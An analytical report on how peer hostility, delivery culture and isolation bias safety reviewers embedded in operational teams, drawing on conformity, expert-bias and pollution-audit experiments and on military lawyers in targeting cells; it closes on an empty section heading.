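# Social and career pressure on safety reviewers embedded in operational teams

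## What embedded reviewers do and how pressure reaches them

An embedded reviewer works day to day within or beside an operational team and judges whether that team's work is safe, lawful or ethical. The team has to deliver something, such as an air strike, a course of treatment, an aircraft, a software product or an AI model. Examples of embedded reviewers include military lawyers who advise on targets during an operation, hospital ethics consultants, the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf, resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants, data protection officers, and the staff or outside evaluators who check AI systems from inside the companies that build them. Their training has little in common, but they all work near colleagues who would often prefer that they approve the work.

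Other reviewers do similar work from further away. An outside inspector belongs to a different organisation, visits or asks for documents, and leaves. A central review office is in the same organisation as the team but separate from it, usually at headquarters, and sees a proposal when the team sends one. In AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface. The paper uses "embedded" only for evaluators who get roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in the developer's offices.

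Where reviewers work does not determine whom they report to. A reporting line is the chain of people who direct a reviewer's work and receive the findings. US meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, but that inspector works for the government. Reviewers can also report to an operational division without working at one of its sites. *OHS specialists* (Bisbau, 2025) examines an energy company in France that moved some of its occupational health and safety specialists from the headquarters division into the divisions that run the industrial sites, which did not necessarily put their offices on a site.

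### Why organisations want reviewers close

That company's management complained that its safety specialists wrote the rules from headquarters, and that some of the rules did not suit the places where operators had to follow them. After the move, the specialists met operators and site managers more often, and one specialist told Bisbau that "some things I understand better than I used to". The study was exploratory and covered a single company, with 22 interviews and 91 hours of observation. Its findings concern what the specialists felt they had learned, not whether accidents fell.

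Charnock and colleagues make a fuller case for embedding reviewers. A reviewer on the premises can sit in on meetings, read internal messages, watch someone demonstrate a system, and compare the written procedure with what people do. When an answer raises a new question, the reviewer can ask it without negotiating another exchange of documents. Staff may also say things in conversation that they would not report formally, including worries they have not raised with their own managers. A reviewer who knows the system can also find a weakness before it causes an incident.

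Embedded reviewers can also raise concerns earlier. By the time a finished proposal reaches a central office, the team has spent money and promised somebody a completion date, so an objection means undoing work. A reviewer working with the team three months earlier could have suggested a different design with little extra work, and nobody would have thought of the suggestion as an objection.

All of this depends on the team's goodwill. People talk freely to a reviewer they trust, but a reviewer who has just held up a launch may stop receiving invitations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who hope for more work from a developer, or who grow close to its staff, have a reason to soften their findings. They add that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see.

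### Where the pressure comes from

Three sources of pressure recur across these occupations: hostility from peers, a culture that rewards delivery, and isolation from fellow reviewers. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

Hostility from peers ranges from coolness at lunch to exclusion from meetings, and it can put pressure on a reviewer without any formal penalty. Researchers who study teams call the absence of such hostility psychological safety, meaning that people can raise concerns and admit mistakes without fear of retaliation or social sanction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, treats psychological safety as central because safety decisions depend on communication. Retaliation is at the severe end of the range and means dismissal, demotion, exclusion or another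 penalty imposed because a reviewer raised a concern.

A culture that rewards delivery can put just as much pressure on a reviewer whom everybody likes. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a 2024 interview with Kerin about the 1974 disaster at an English chemical works, the safety scholar Andrew Hopkins said that staff are almost always under pressure to produce more, meet deadlines and cut costs, often with financial incentives. Some technical staff will see that a plan is too risky, he said, but they generally report to fairly junior business managers, so nobody higher up hears them. If the same manager also writes the performance rating on which a reviewer's promotion, pay or next post depends, the reviewer is under pressure not to object, even if nobody makes a threat, because an objection inconveniences the person who decides that rating.

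The same pressure exists higher in the organization. Hopkins describes "enormous pressure on subordinates" to gloss over problems and give boards the assurances they expect. Kroll and colleagues mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News".

Isolation gets less attention, and Bisbau gives the clearest account of it. At headquarters, the safety specialists had worked in pairs or trios on shared themes. After the move, they kept their specialties but worked on them alone, and many were travelling or by themselves in a territory. Specialists in different divisions sometimes tackled the same subject without knowing it. One said that the specialists from all three divisions needed a forum where they could meet and agree, but she did not feel she could make herself heard. Bisbau does not report that anyone dropped an objection as a result. This could plausibly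 happen, though, because a lone reviewer cannot find out whether colleagues elsewhere have refused the same request and can test a doubt only against the team's opinion.

### What pressure does to a review

Pressure can spoil a review in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A withheld objection is a concern that the reviewer does not raise, or raises in weaker form, despite knowing that something is wrong.

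A reviewer's judgement shifts when affiliation, incentives or the views of colleagues change what the reviewer sincerely believes. The inquiry into Flixborough, which Kerin quotes, concluded that the desire to resume production led people there to "overlook the fact that it was potentially hazardous". They were plant staff, not reviewers, but their case is similar because, on the inquiry's account, they failed to notice the danger rather than suppressing a warning about it. Capture is a gradual shift in which a reviewer adopts the interests or outlook of the people under review.

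A team bypasses a reviewer by leaving them out, consulting them too late, or choosing a more agreeable reviewer. The reviewer's courage and clear judgment make no difference in these cases.

Pressure can also cause a sound objection to be overruled, which is a failure of the decision rather than the review. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from controlling the decision.

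Real cases can be hard to classify. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits. The revised model would look the same whether the risk staff still believed the first result and gave in, or had persuaded themselves that the old assumptions were too gloomy.

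An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a team produces 100 proposals, 20 of which are unsafe. Reviewer A recognises 16 of the unsafe ones but raises only 12. Reviewer B recognises 12 and raises all 12. Now suppose each reviewer also has a second channel for raising concerns that bypasses the operational team's own managers, and assume, generously, that it works every time.

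| Invented figures | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe proposals | 20 | 20 |
| Recognised as unsafe | 16 | 12 |
| Raised with the team | 12 | 12 |
| Withheld | 4 | 0 |
| Never recognised | 4 | 8 |
| Raised in total, with a perfect second channel | 16 | 12 |

Without the second channel, A and B have the same visible record, with 12 objections each and eight unsafe proposals that go ahead. An auditor reading the files could not tell A from B. The second channel recovers A's four withheld objections, or two if A trusts it only half the time. It recovers nothing from B, however much B trusts it, because B thinks the other eight proposals are fine. Catching those would require someone else to review them.

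Bypassing the reviewer can produce the same total. A hypothetical reviewer C recognises four in five unsafe proposals and raises every one they recognise, but the team sends C only 75 of the 100 proposals, including 15 of the unsafe ones. C therefore raises 12. Requiring review of every proposal would increase that to 16, but the second channel would do little, because C cannot report proposals they have never seen.

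B may have missed the eight unsafe proposals because B is less good at the job, not because pressure shifted B's judgement. To blame pressure, one would have to know that B would have recognised more of them while working somewhere else, and B's own files can't show that. Kroll and colleagues draw a related distinction between whether people can raise the hazards they have identified, which depends on psychological safety, and which hazards anyone sees at all, which depends on the diversity of the people looking.

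### The main kinds of protection

Organisations and lawmakers have a fairly small stock of protections to draw on:

- A separate reporting line takes the reviewer's findings to senior specialists instead of to the manager who must deliver the work.
- Independent rating and pay put the performance rating in the hands of someone outside the team and keep bonuses for output or profit away from the reviewer.
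- Protection from dismissal stops an employer from removing or penalising a reviewer for doing the job.
- Rotation moves reviewers to another site or team after a fixed time, to limit attachment.
- A second channel carries a concern past the operational team's own managers, for instance to a board or a regulator.
- Stop authority is the formal power to halt or delay the work until somebody resolves the objection.
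- The company of other reviewers gives a reviewer people outside the team with whom to compare doubts.

Some designs try to keep safety specialists close to operational teams without making them dependent on those teams. Hopkins wants the specialists to play an active part inside business units but report to the chief executive through an independent line, via a chief engineer or chief risk officer. Senior people in that line would rate the specialists, who would get no bonus for production, profit or cost reduction. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, which Hopkins wrote with two colleagues, proposes much the same compromise, with experts located at the operating units but reporting to high-level specialists elsewhere.

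Hopkins told Kerin that bp adopted this structure after its Deepwater Horizon accident and that process safety improved significantly. He gave no figures, and the design is his own recommendation. He also said in the interview that companies that survive a disaster change their culture for a while, until memories fade and people move on. Some of bp's improvement might therefore have happened under any structure.

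Worse, people with stop authority may not use it. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". It found that safety staff on the shuttle programme frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support.

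A reviewer who stops the work on personal judgement alone takes all the blame for the delay. Kroll and colleagues argue that prior agreement within the organisation to treat a given concern as decisive is what matters, so that nobody has to argue the matter each time. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, they hold back new features. Leaders can often override the limit, but the process is designed to make that difficult.

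Protections also have drawbacks, and some depend on other protections. Charnock and colleagues point out that rotation loses continuity because each newcomer has to learn the systems. In the invented example, a replacement for B might be less attached to the team but at first recognise no more than B did. A designated senior safety officer may have personal reasons to play down a difficult finding, so Charnock and colleagues want another route to the board and, in exceptional cases, to government. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic who lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They add that experiments with an assigned devil's advocate find limited effects when the group sees the dissent as a procedural exercise.

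### What the evidence can show

Most of what researchers know about these pressures comes from interviews and surveys. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys, and two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Agreement across so many papers is good evidence that practitioners feel the pressure, and the interviews describe the forms it takes in detail, but they provide very little evidence of how many unsafe products companies released because of it.

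Researchers who rely on interviews will also tend to find plenty of silence and little capture, whatever the true proportions are. Reviewer A can tell them about the four objections A kept back, but Reviewer B has nothing to report, because a shifted judgement feels like ordinary agreement.

Accident inquiries have documents and a known outcome, but they start from failures, so they seldom count the reviewers who objected under the same pressure and succeeded. Counting objections is also misleading, because a reviewer whose early advice fixes a design has no objection on file and looks much like one who said nothing.

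To measure reviewers' errors, researchers need cases where someone already knows the right answer, and to attribute those errors to pressure, they also need comparable reviewers who worked without it. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without pressure can provide both, but usually with a simpler task and much lower stakes than a reviewer faces at work.

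## Experiments on whether affiliation and pay change a reviewer's findings

In three well-known experiments, researchers varied the pressure on people making a judgement and measured how much their answers changed. The participants were students comparing the lengths of lines, forensic experts scoring offenders, and auditors measuring factory pollution. None of them worked day to day beside a team that wanted their approval, so the results apply only partly to embedded reviewers. But the experiments separate pressures that usually occur together in a workplace: being the only person who disagrees, working for one side, and depending on the people under review for the next job.

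### Disagreeing alone

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, studied how people respond when everyone else in the room contradicts them. He described the work briefly in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) and at length in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956).

In an experiment by Solomon Asch, a male college student joined a group for what he thought was a test of visual judgement. The group looked at one line, and each person in turn said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student sat second to last, so he heard nearly all the answers before giving his own. Asch had told the others to answer firmly but not to argue with the student, look straight at him or act surprised, and nobody threatened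 him.

The 123 students, from three colleges, gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on those 12 rounds. When 37 comparable students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, fewer than 1% of the answers were wrong. Twenty-nine of the 123 students made no errors. The other three-quarters gave way at least once, and about a quarter of all 123 made eight or more errors.

Asch then changed the make-up of the group and the way the student answered.

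| What the student faced | Wrong answers when the majority was wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody else's answers | Under 1% |
| One opponent | Almost none |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| The full group, unanimous | 36.8% |
| The full group, plus one partner who answered correctly | About a quarter of the unanimous rate |
| The full group, plus one dissenter who was more wrong than the majority | 9% |
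| The full group, unanimous, but the student answered in writing | 12.5% |

Having more than three opponents made little difference, but whether they were unanimous mattered a great deal. A single dissenter reduced participants' errors even when he was also wrong. When his answers were worse than the majority's, errors fell to 9%. When they were wrong by less than the majority's, errors fell by only about a third. This suggests that a lone reviewer will find it much easier to speak if one other person openly disagrees with the team, even for poor reasons.

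How the reviewer loses such an ally also matters. Asch (1955) had a partner answer correctly for the first six rounds, and with his support 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of students who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. Transferring one of two reviewers may therefore do less damage than having one of them begin to side with the team. However, Asch tested the effect of the partner's absence only over minutes, while a transferred reviewer could be gone for months.

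Asch replicated his main result in several variations. The error rate was 39% among 11 students who compared the brightness of two discs, 24.5% among 11 who compared much thinner lines, and 37.6% among 19 who sat through 36 misleading rounds instead of 12. In the long version, the error rate stayed roughly level after the first round, and most people decided early how to respond and kept to it. However, we can't learn anything about capture from a twenty-minute session.

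These were all male American students, and most did not have to work with the others afterwards. One of the three colleges came a little closer to a workplace, because the majority there often included the student's acquaintances and sometimes his friends. The error rate there was 33.4%, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Asch had the impression that these students felt the conflict most deeply, but their schooling had also stressed self-reliance, which might have counteracted any effect of friendship.

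Asch's task differed from a reviewer's job mainly in that anyone could see which line was right. A reviewer has to decide questions such as whether a test covered enough cases, and the engineers may know more about the subject. It is then sensible to give their view some weight, but this makes it harder for the reviewer to tell whether the evidence is good or many people simply agree. That would make the pressure stronger than it was in Asch's experiment. Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the pressure. One of Asch's participants thought he would have held out on a political question. Another said he might have been more affected if the matter had been serious and the group had seemed to resent him.

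### What the students believed

The same mild pressure changed some students' judgements and led others to withhold objections. When Asch interviewed them immediately afterwards, some of those who had gone along with the group said they had decided it must be right, even though the lines still looked different to them. Others thought the group was wrong but could not bear to stand out. A very few insisted that every answer they gave had looked correct at the time. Asch doubted that they had actually seen the lines differently. He thought it more likely that they had let themselves become confused and adopted the group's answer without noticing.

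The interviews do not reliably show how many errors were compliance, but the written version of Asch's test gives a rough estimate. Fourteen students heard the majority speak and then wrote down their own answers. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate. If they were typical, around two-thirds of the errors in the main experiment came from having to disagree out loud. Asch cautioned that 14 people were too few for a conclusive statistical comparison with the main group. The answers were also not fully private, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's, so some of the remaining errors may have been compliance too.

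The written version is a reason to let reviewers record their findings where the team cannot watch, although this, like a second channel, would recover only objections they had been withholding.

Asch asked 58 students how often they had answered with the group against their own first choice. Those who had stayed independent were nearly always accurate. Among the rest, only two gave the right number and everyone else guessed too low. Students who had gone along ten or twelve times commonly remembered one or two. Asch attributed most of this to reluctance to admit it. Students who had a partner liked him and said that he inspired confidence, but wrongly denied that he was the reason they had held out. Interviews with embedded reviewers may therefore undercount withheld objections as well as shifted judgements.

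Several students came to believe that the majority was probably right but still reported what they saw, because the experimenter had asked for an accurate answer and they felt bound to give one. A clear duty to record findings might help a reviewer do the same. Many students also told Asch that they had settled on an answer before the first person spoke. He thought this helped considerably, but he had not tested it. Workplaces could easily try it by having reviewers write down their views before a meeting starts.

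### Working for one side

American courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists about how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution and defence can each hire their own expert. If the two disagree, the obvious suspicion is that each is helping the side that pays. As the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*, real trials can't show whether being hired changed the experts' judgement, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. The two might have disagreed before they were hired.

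In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files. They deceived the experts about which side they were working for, leading some, chosen at random, to believe it was the prosecution and the rest to believe it was the defence. Everyone scored the same four files, which according to Big Think came from real past cases, on two widely used risk assessment instruments. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

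The largest effect was a Cohen's d of 0.85, which means the two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a gap of this size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The experiment compared the two sides only with each other, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts, the defence's experts or both shifted their scores.

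An expert's side is likely to matter more for the items in a scoring scheme that call for judgment. An offender's age and previous convictions are in the file, but a rating of remorse is an opinion, and both a generous and a harsh reading can be defended. The same should hold for a safety checklist, where "Is the remaining risk acceptable?" leaves a reviewer much more room for judgment than "Did the team run the test?"

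After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts the scores so that they could see how they compared. *Bias in the Court*, in Pacific Standard, reports that the experts still did not see themselves as biased. This fits a sincere shift in judgement better than deliberate favouritism, though an expert who had knowingly helped a client would be unlikely to admit it. Each expert could also reasonably deny being biased, since a prosecution expert who gave a high score might just be a strict scorer. The bias shows up only when one compares the two groups' averages.

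An organisation with a single embedded reviewer has no such averages to compare. One with several could use this method by sending the same file to reviewers in different teams and telling each that it came from their own team. If reviewers consistently judged proposals more leniently when they believed them to be their own team's, that would be evidence of allegiance that interviews could not provide.

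Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the researchers were surprised by how easy the effect was to find. The experts had no long history with their supposed client and no colleagues there to disappoint, whereas an embedded reviewer may have years of both, so the experiment could understate the problem. But an expert in a trial may assume that the other side will bring its own expert, while a reviewer whose stated job is to find fault sees the role differently. The experiment makes it plausible that affiliation alone can shift an expert's judgement quickly, but it does not measure how much affiliation shifts a safety reviewer's.

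### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

Pollution auditors in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, skewed their findings even though pollution can be measured with instruments, which should leave much less room for judgment than assessing an offender does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years there working with the state's environmental regulator for their study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

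Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain plants with the potential to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picked a certified audit firm and paid it directly. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured water and air pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. A plant that disliked its report could hire a different firm the next year, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

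Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300. Plants under the ordinary system that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Most of the plants were textile plants, and auditing one properly cost around 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

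The researchers had independent engineering colleges make repeat visits, called backchecks, to measure the plants' actual emissions. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually soon after the auditor's visit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors working under the ordinary system reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

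Across all pollutants, 55.7% of backcheck readings were within the limit. The auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher, which means they recorded roughly two in three violations as compliant.

The rules already allowed the regulator to strip auditors of their certificates for false reports, and they barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. This rotation evidently did not keep the auditors honest, likely in part because the plant also chose the next auditor. A bank regulator that rotates its own examiners chooses the replacements itself.

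### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor drawn at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

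False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. By the same rough estimate as before, auditors under the new rules still reported about one violation in seven as compliant. For chimney particles, 39% of their readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the reform can't explain that difference. A firm that reports violations at one plant while hiding them at another can still recognize pollution. Auditors in the ordinary system were mostly being paid to make statements they knew were false, which is why changing the incentives worked so well. The same change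 might not work on an expert who honestly believes the convenient answer.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of it, since the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

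Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Similarly, protecting embedded reviewers may make their findings more truthful, but the team has a reason to change its work only if someone with power over it acts on those findings.

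### Which parts might work inside an organisation

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately and expected the parts to depend on one another. If the plant still chose the auditor, backchecks would have to outweigh the business an auditor could win by being known as lenient. Without backchecks, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

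The study offers some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at the plants under these rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This is decent evidence that the bonus mattered, but it rests on timing, not random assignment. Backchecks may also have had an effect. Near the end of the study, the colleges began checking plants under the ordinary system, and audit firms that had recently been checked at those plants reported more accurately there. Higher pay by itself looks less promising. Duflo and colleagues point to earlier research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

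Random assignment would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. It worked there because an auditor could visit an unfamiliar plant, take samples and leave. Assigning a new embedded reviewer for every decision would lose the familiarity that makes embedding useful. Organisations could still prevent teams from picking agreeable reviewers by having someone outside the team choose. Paying reviewers from a central budget is easier to arrange, but it offers weaker protection than it did in Gujarat because the money and promotions still come from an employer that wants the product finished.

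Backchecks suit the parts of a review that have a definite answer, such as whether a test took place and what it measured. A second measurement of chimney smoke is close to the truth, so it can be used to check the first. A second reviewer's view on whether an AI model is safe to release is still an opinion, and a bonus for matching it would reward reviewers for guessing what the second reviewer will say. That would bring back some of the pressure to conform seen in Asch's experiments.

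Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot psychologically remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, better incentives should not help much, yet in Gujarat they helped a lot. But the experiment barely tests the argument for reviewers who work alongside a team every day, because the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at a plant and were not colleagues of the people there.

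Some research on credit rating agencies, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, is closer to the case of reviewers who share an employer with the people they check. Griffin and Tang compared two teams paid by the same agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business and its clients. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Analysts were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the surveillance team may have had better analysts or better information.

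## Military lawyers in targeting cells

A targeting cell is the group in a military headquarters that works out what the force will attack and how. It includes intelligence analysts, operations officers, specialists in weapons and their effects, and usually a military lawyer. The US armed forces call their lawyers judge advocates, or JAGs, after the Judge Advocate General who heads the legal branch of a service. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025), a primer by four former senior figures in US military law, reports that about 5,000 of them serve on active duty. Many spend their time on courts-martial, contracts or soldiers' wills, and only some advise on strikes.

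Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, requires governments that have joined it to make sure that legal advisers "are available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level". The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both use lawyers heavily in choosing targets. A government can comply with Article 82 while letting commanders rate their own lawyers, and it does not require commanders to follow the advice.

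### From proposal to strike

In a hypothetical planned strike, an analyst believes that an armed group stores rockets in a warehouse and proposes it as a target. Staff compare the address with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Weapons specialists suggest a bomb and estimate how many civilians it might kill or injure. The file then goes to the lawyer, who typically has days to read it and can send it back with questions.

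The lawyer has to decide whether the warehouse is a military objective. Under the Protocol, it is one if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A warehouse full of rockets would qualify, but the analyst may have only one informer's word that the rockets are there. Even if the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, and there is no formula for comparing the two. The lawyer also asks about precautions, such as a smaller bomb, a warning, or an attack at night when the workers have gone home, and checks that this commander has the authority to order the strike. The commander then approves the plan, asks for changes or drops it. Someone has to check again shortly before the attack, because a family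 may have moved in since the analyst wrote the file.

In an urgent strike, all this happens within minutes. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Cohen, 2025) describes such a case in a story based loosely on a military lawyer's published essay and on Cohen's observations as an Army officer. A pager wakes a judge advocate, four months into a deployment, after three hours of sleep. A screen in the operations centre shows drone video of a man standing near a small building. More than a hundred people have worked to find him. The commander quickly explains the situation and asks, "Can I kill him?"

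A military lawyer in a targeting cell may think a strike would probably be unlawful because the target is too close to a building, while the commander insists that the team can hit him precisely enough to avoid the building. The lawyer could stretch the legal argument to approve the strike, and has to decide in front of everyone in the room.

The legal questions are the same in both cases, but the lawyer's position is different. In the planned strike, the lawyer can propose waiting for nightfall before anyone has committed to a time. In the urgent one, the lawyer speaks last, aloud, after everyone else in the room has made their opinion obvious, much as Asch's students did. The lawyer also relies on the team's account of the weapon's accuracy and the man's identity, with no time to check either.

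Judge advocates have no authority to stop a strike. Baker and colleagues give the usual formula, "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and add that the commander must choose among lawful options. The commander remains accountable for the result whatever the lawyer advised. In practice, the lawyer's approval matters more than the formula implies. Cohen describes it as one of the boxes a commander must check before ordering a drone strike. A recorded objection would also be awkward for everyone involved if the strike went wrong.

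Cohen argues that a judge advocate is unlikely to face legal liability for bad advice, because prosecutors would probably charge the commander instead. A lawyer who wrongly approves a strike may therefore suffer less professionally than one who correctly objects to it. However, Cohen also cites accounts of military lawyers with post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

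### Whether closeness restrains commanders

Laura Dickinson, a law professor, interviewed US judge advocates about their service in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), she used the interviews and organisational theory to explain when lawyers embedded with troops get commanders to follow the law. She concluded that the lawyers do best when they are integrated with the troops, understand the legal rules and feel committed to them, have their own professional hierarchy, and can affect whether people are punished or rewarded for their conduct.

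Integration lets the lawyer hear about a plan early, from people who trust them. The separate hierarchy gives the lawyer a second channel within the military for pursuing a disagreement. A brigade's lawyer can call a more senior lawyer at the headquarters above, who can raise the matter with a higher-ranking commander.

For *The War Lawyers* (2020), Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, spent several years on fieldwork and interviewed more than 50 US and Israeli military lawyers about air strikes in Iraq, Afghanistan, Gaza and the West Bank. He found that lawyers restrained violence but also enabled it, made it look legitimate and sometimes extended it. He also argues that legal ideas and policies passed between the two countries and widened the range of people and things that their forces treated as lawful targets. A lawyer who faithfully applies a wide definition will approve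 more strikes without giving in to pressure. Levin and Jones (2024) similarly argue in *Inside the Kill Chain* that close legal supervision of war has not necessarily reduced its brutality.

Dickinson and Jones may be describing some of the same behaviour. Suppose a team proposes ten strikes, each expected to kill six civilians. The lawyer considers that excessive and helps the team redesign all ten, so that each is expected to kill one. What the lawyer has achieved depends on what the commander would have done otherwise:

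| Invented figures | Expected civilian deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Commander goes ahead with the original ten strikes | 60 |
| Team redesigns all ten with the lawyer's help | 10 |
| Commander drops all ten after a plain objection | 0 |

If the commander would have gone ahead regardless, the lawyer has prevented 50 deaths, but if the commander would have accepted a refusal, the lawyer has made ten more deaths likely. Even in the second case, the lawyer may have done nothing wrong, because all ten redesigned strikes could still be lawful. This difference explains why a lawyer can sincerely report having restrained a commander while Jones, looking at the same file, sees a strike that the lawyer made possible. Interviews alone can't establish which account is right, because the lawyer seldom knows what the commander would have done.

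Neither Jones's book nor Dickinson's article measures how often lawyers withheld objections. Both rely largely on military lawyers' accounts of their own work, which may understate how often they kept quiet, since the students in Asch's conformity experiments badly underestimated how often they had gone along with the group. Dickinson's interviewees also had reason to remember the times they persuaded somebody. Jones's sample is larger and covers two countries, but his claim that lawyers extended violence depends on a comparison with a war fought without them, which nobody can observe.

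Hillman (2011), in *Mission Creep in Military Lawyering*, accepts Dickinson's view that integration helped judge advocates object to unlawful orders and persuade others to follow the law. But she worries about the growth of their work. A review panel estimated that 65% of the Navy legal corps' practice was already in operational law, which covers advice on military operations. Hillman argues that lawyers who do everything the military needs may come to identify with it so strongly that they treat law as another way to achieve its goals. Only their personal fortitude would then hold them back. This would be capture, even if no commander had ever threatened them.

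The wording of the law leaves plenty of room for social and career pressure to influence legal advice, because "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions are matters of judgement on which two careful lawyers can disagree. Murrie and colleagues found that merely believing they worked for one side shifted forensic experts' scores. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on military lawyers, who wear the same uniform as the people they advise and sometimes face the same physical danger.

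### Helping to write the report afterwards

A clear warning about military lawyers who grow too close to a unit comes from Australia and concerns their conduct after an operation. In November 2020, the Australian Defence Force published the findings of an inquiry by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, into the conduct of its special forces in Afghanistan. Brereton found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, none of which he considered a debatable decision made in the heat of battle.

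After a raid, the unit sent a report up the chain of command. The inquiry found that units routinely embellished these reports and that legal officers helped word them. Standard phrases made each killing appear to comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. They also made higher headquarters less likely to ask questions.

A legal officer who had stayed at the base knew only what the soldiers said. Tidying up their language could have seemed like ordinary help to an officer who didn't know the story was false. But the officer was also the person best able to notice that an account did not justify a killing, and was instead helping to make it do so. Headquarters then received a report that used the right legal terms, with no sign of which words had come from the soldiers. Investigating complaints, the usual second check, also worked badly because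 investigators tended to dismiss Afghan villagers as insurgent propagandists or people after compensation.

The inquiry mostly covered ground raids, so it offers little evidence about how lawyers judge an air strike in advance. The problem it found would be fairly easy to reduce, though. Soldiers could first submit an account in their own words, and the lawyer could add a separate legal assessment. A more senior reader could then compare the two.

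### The commander's rating

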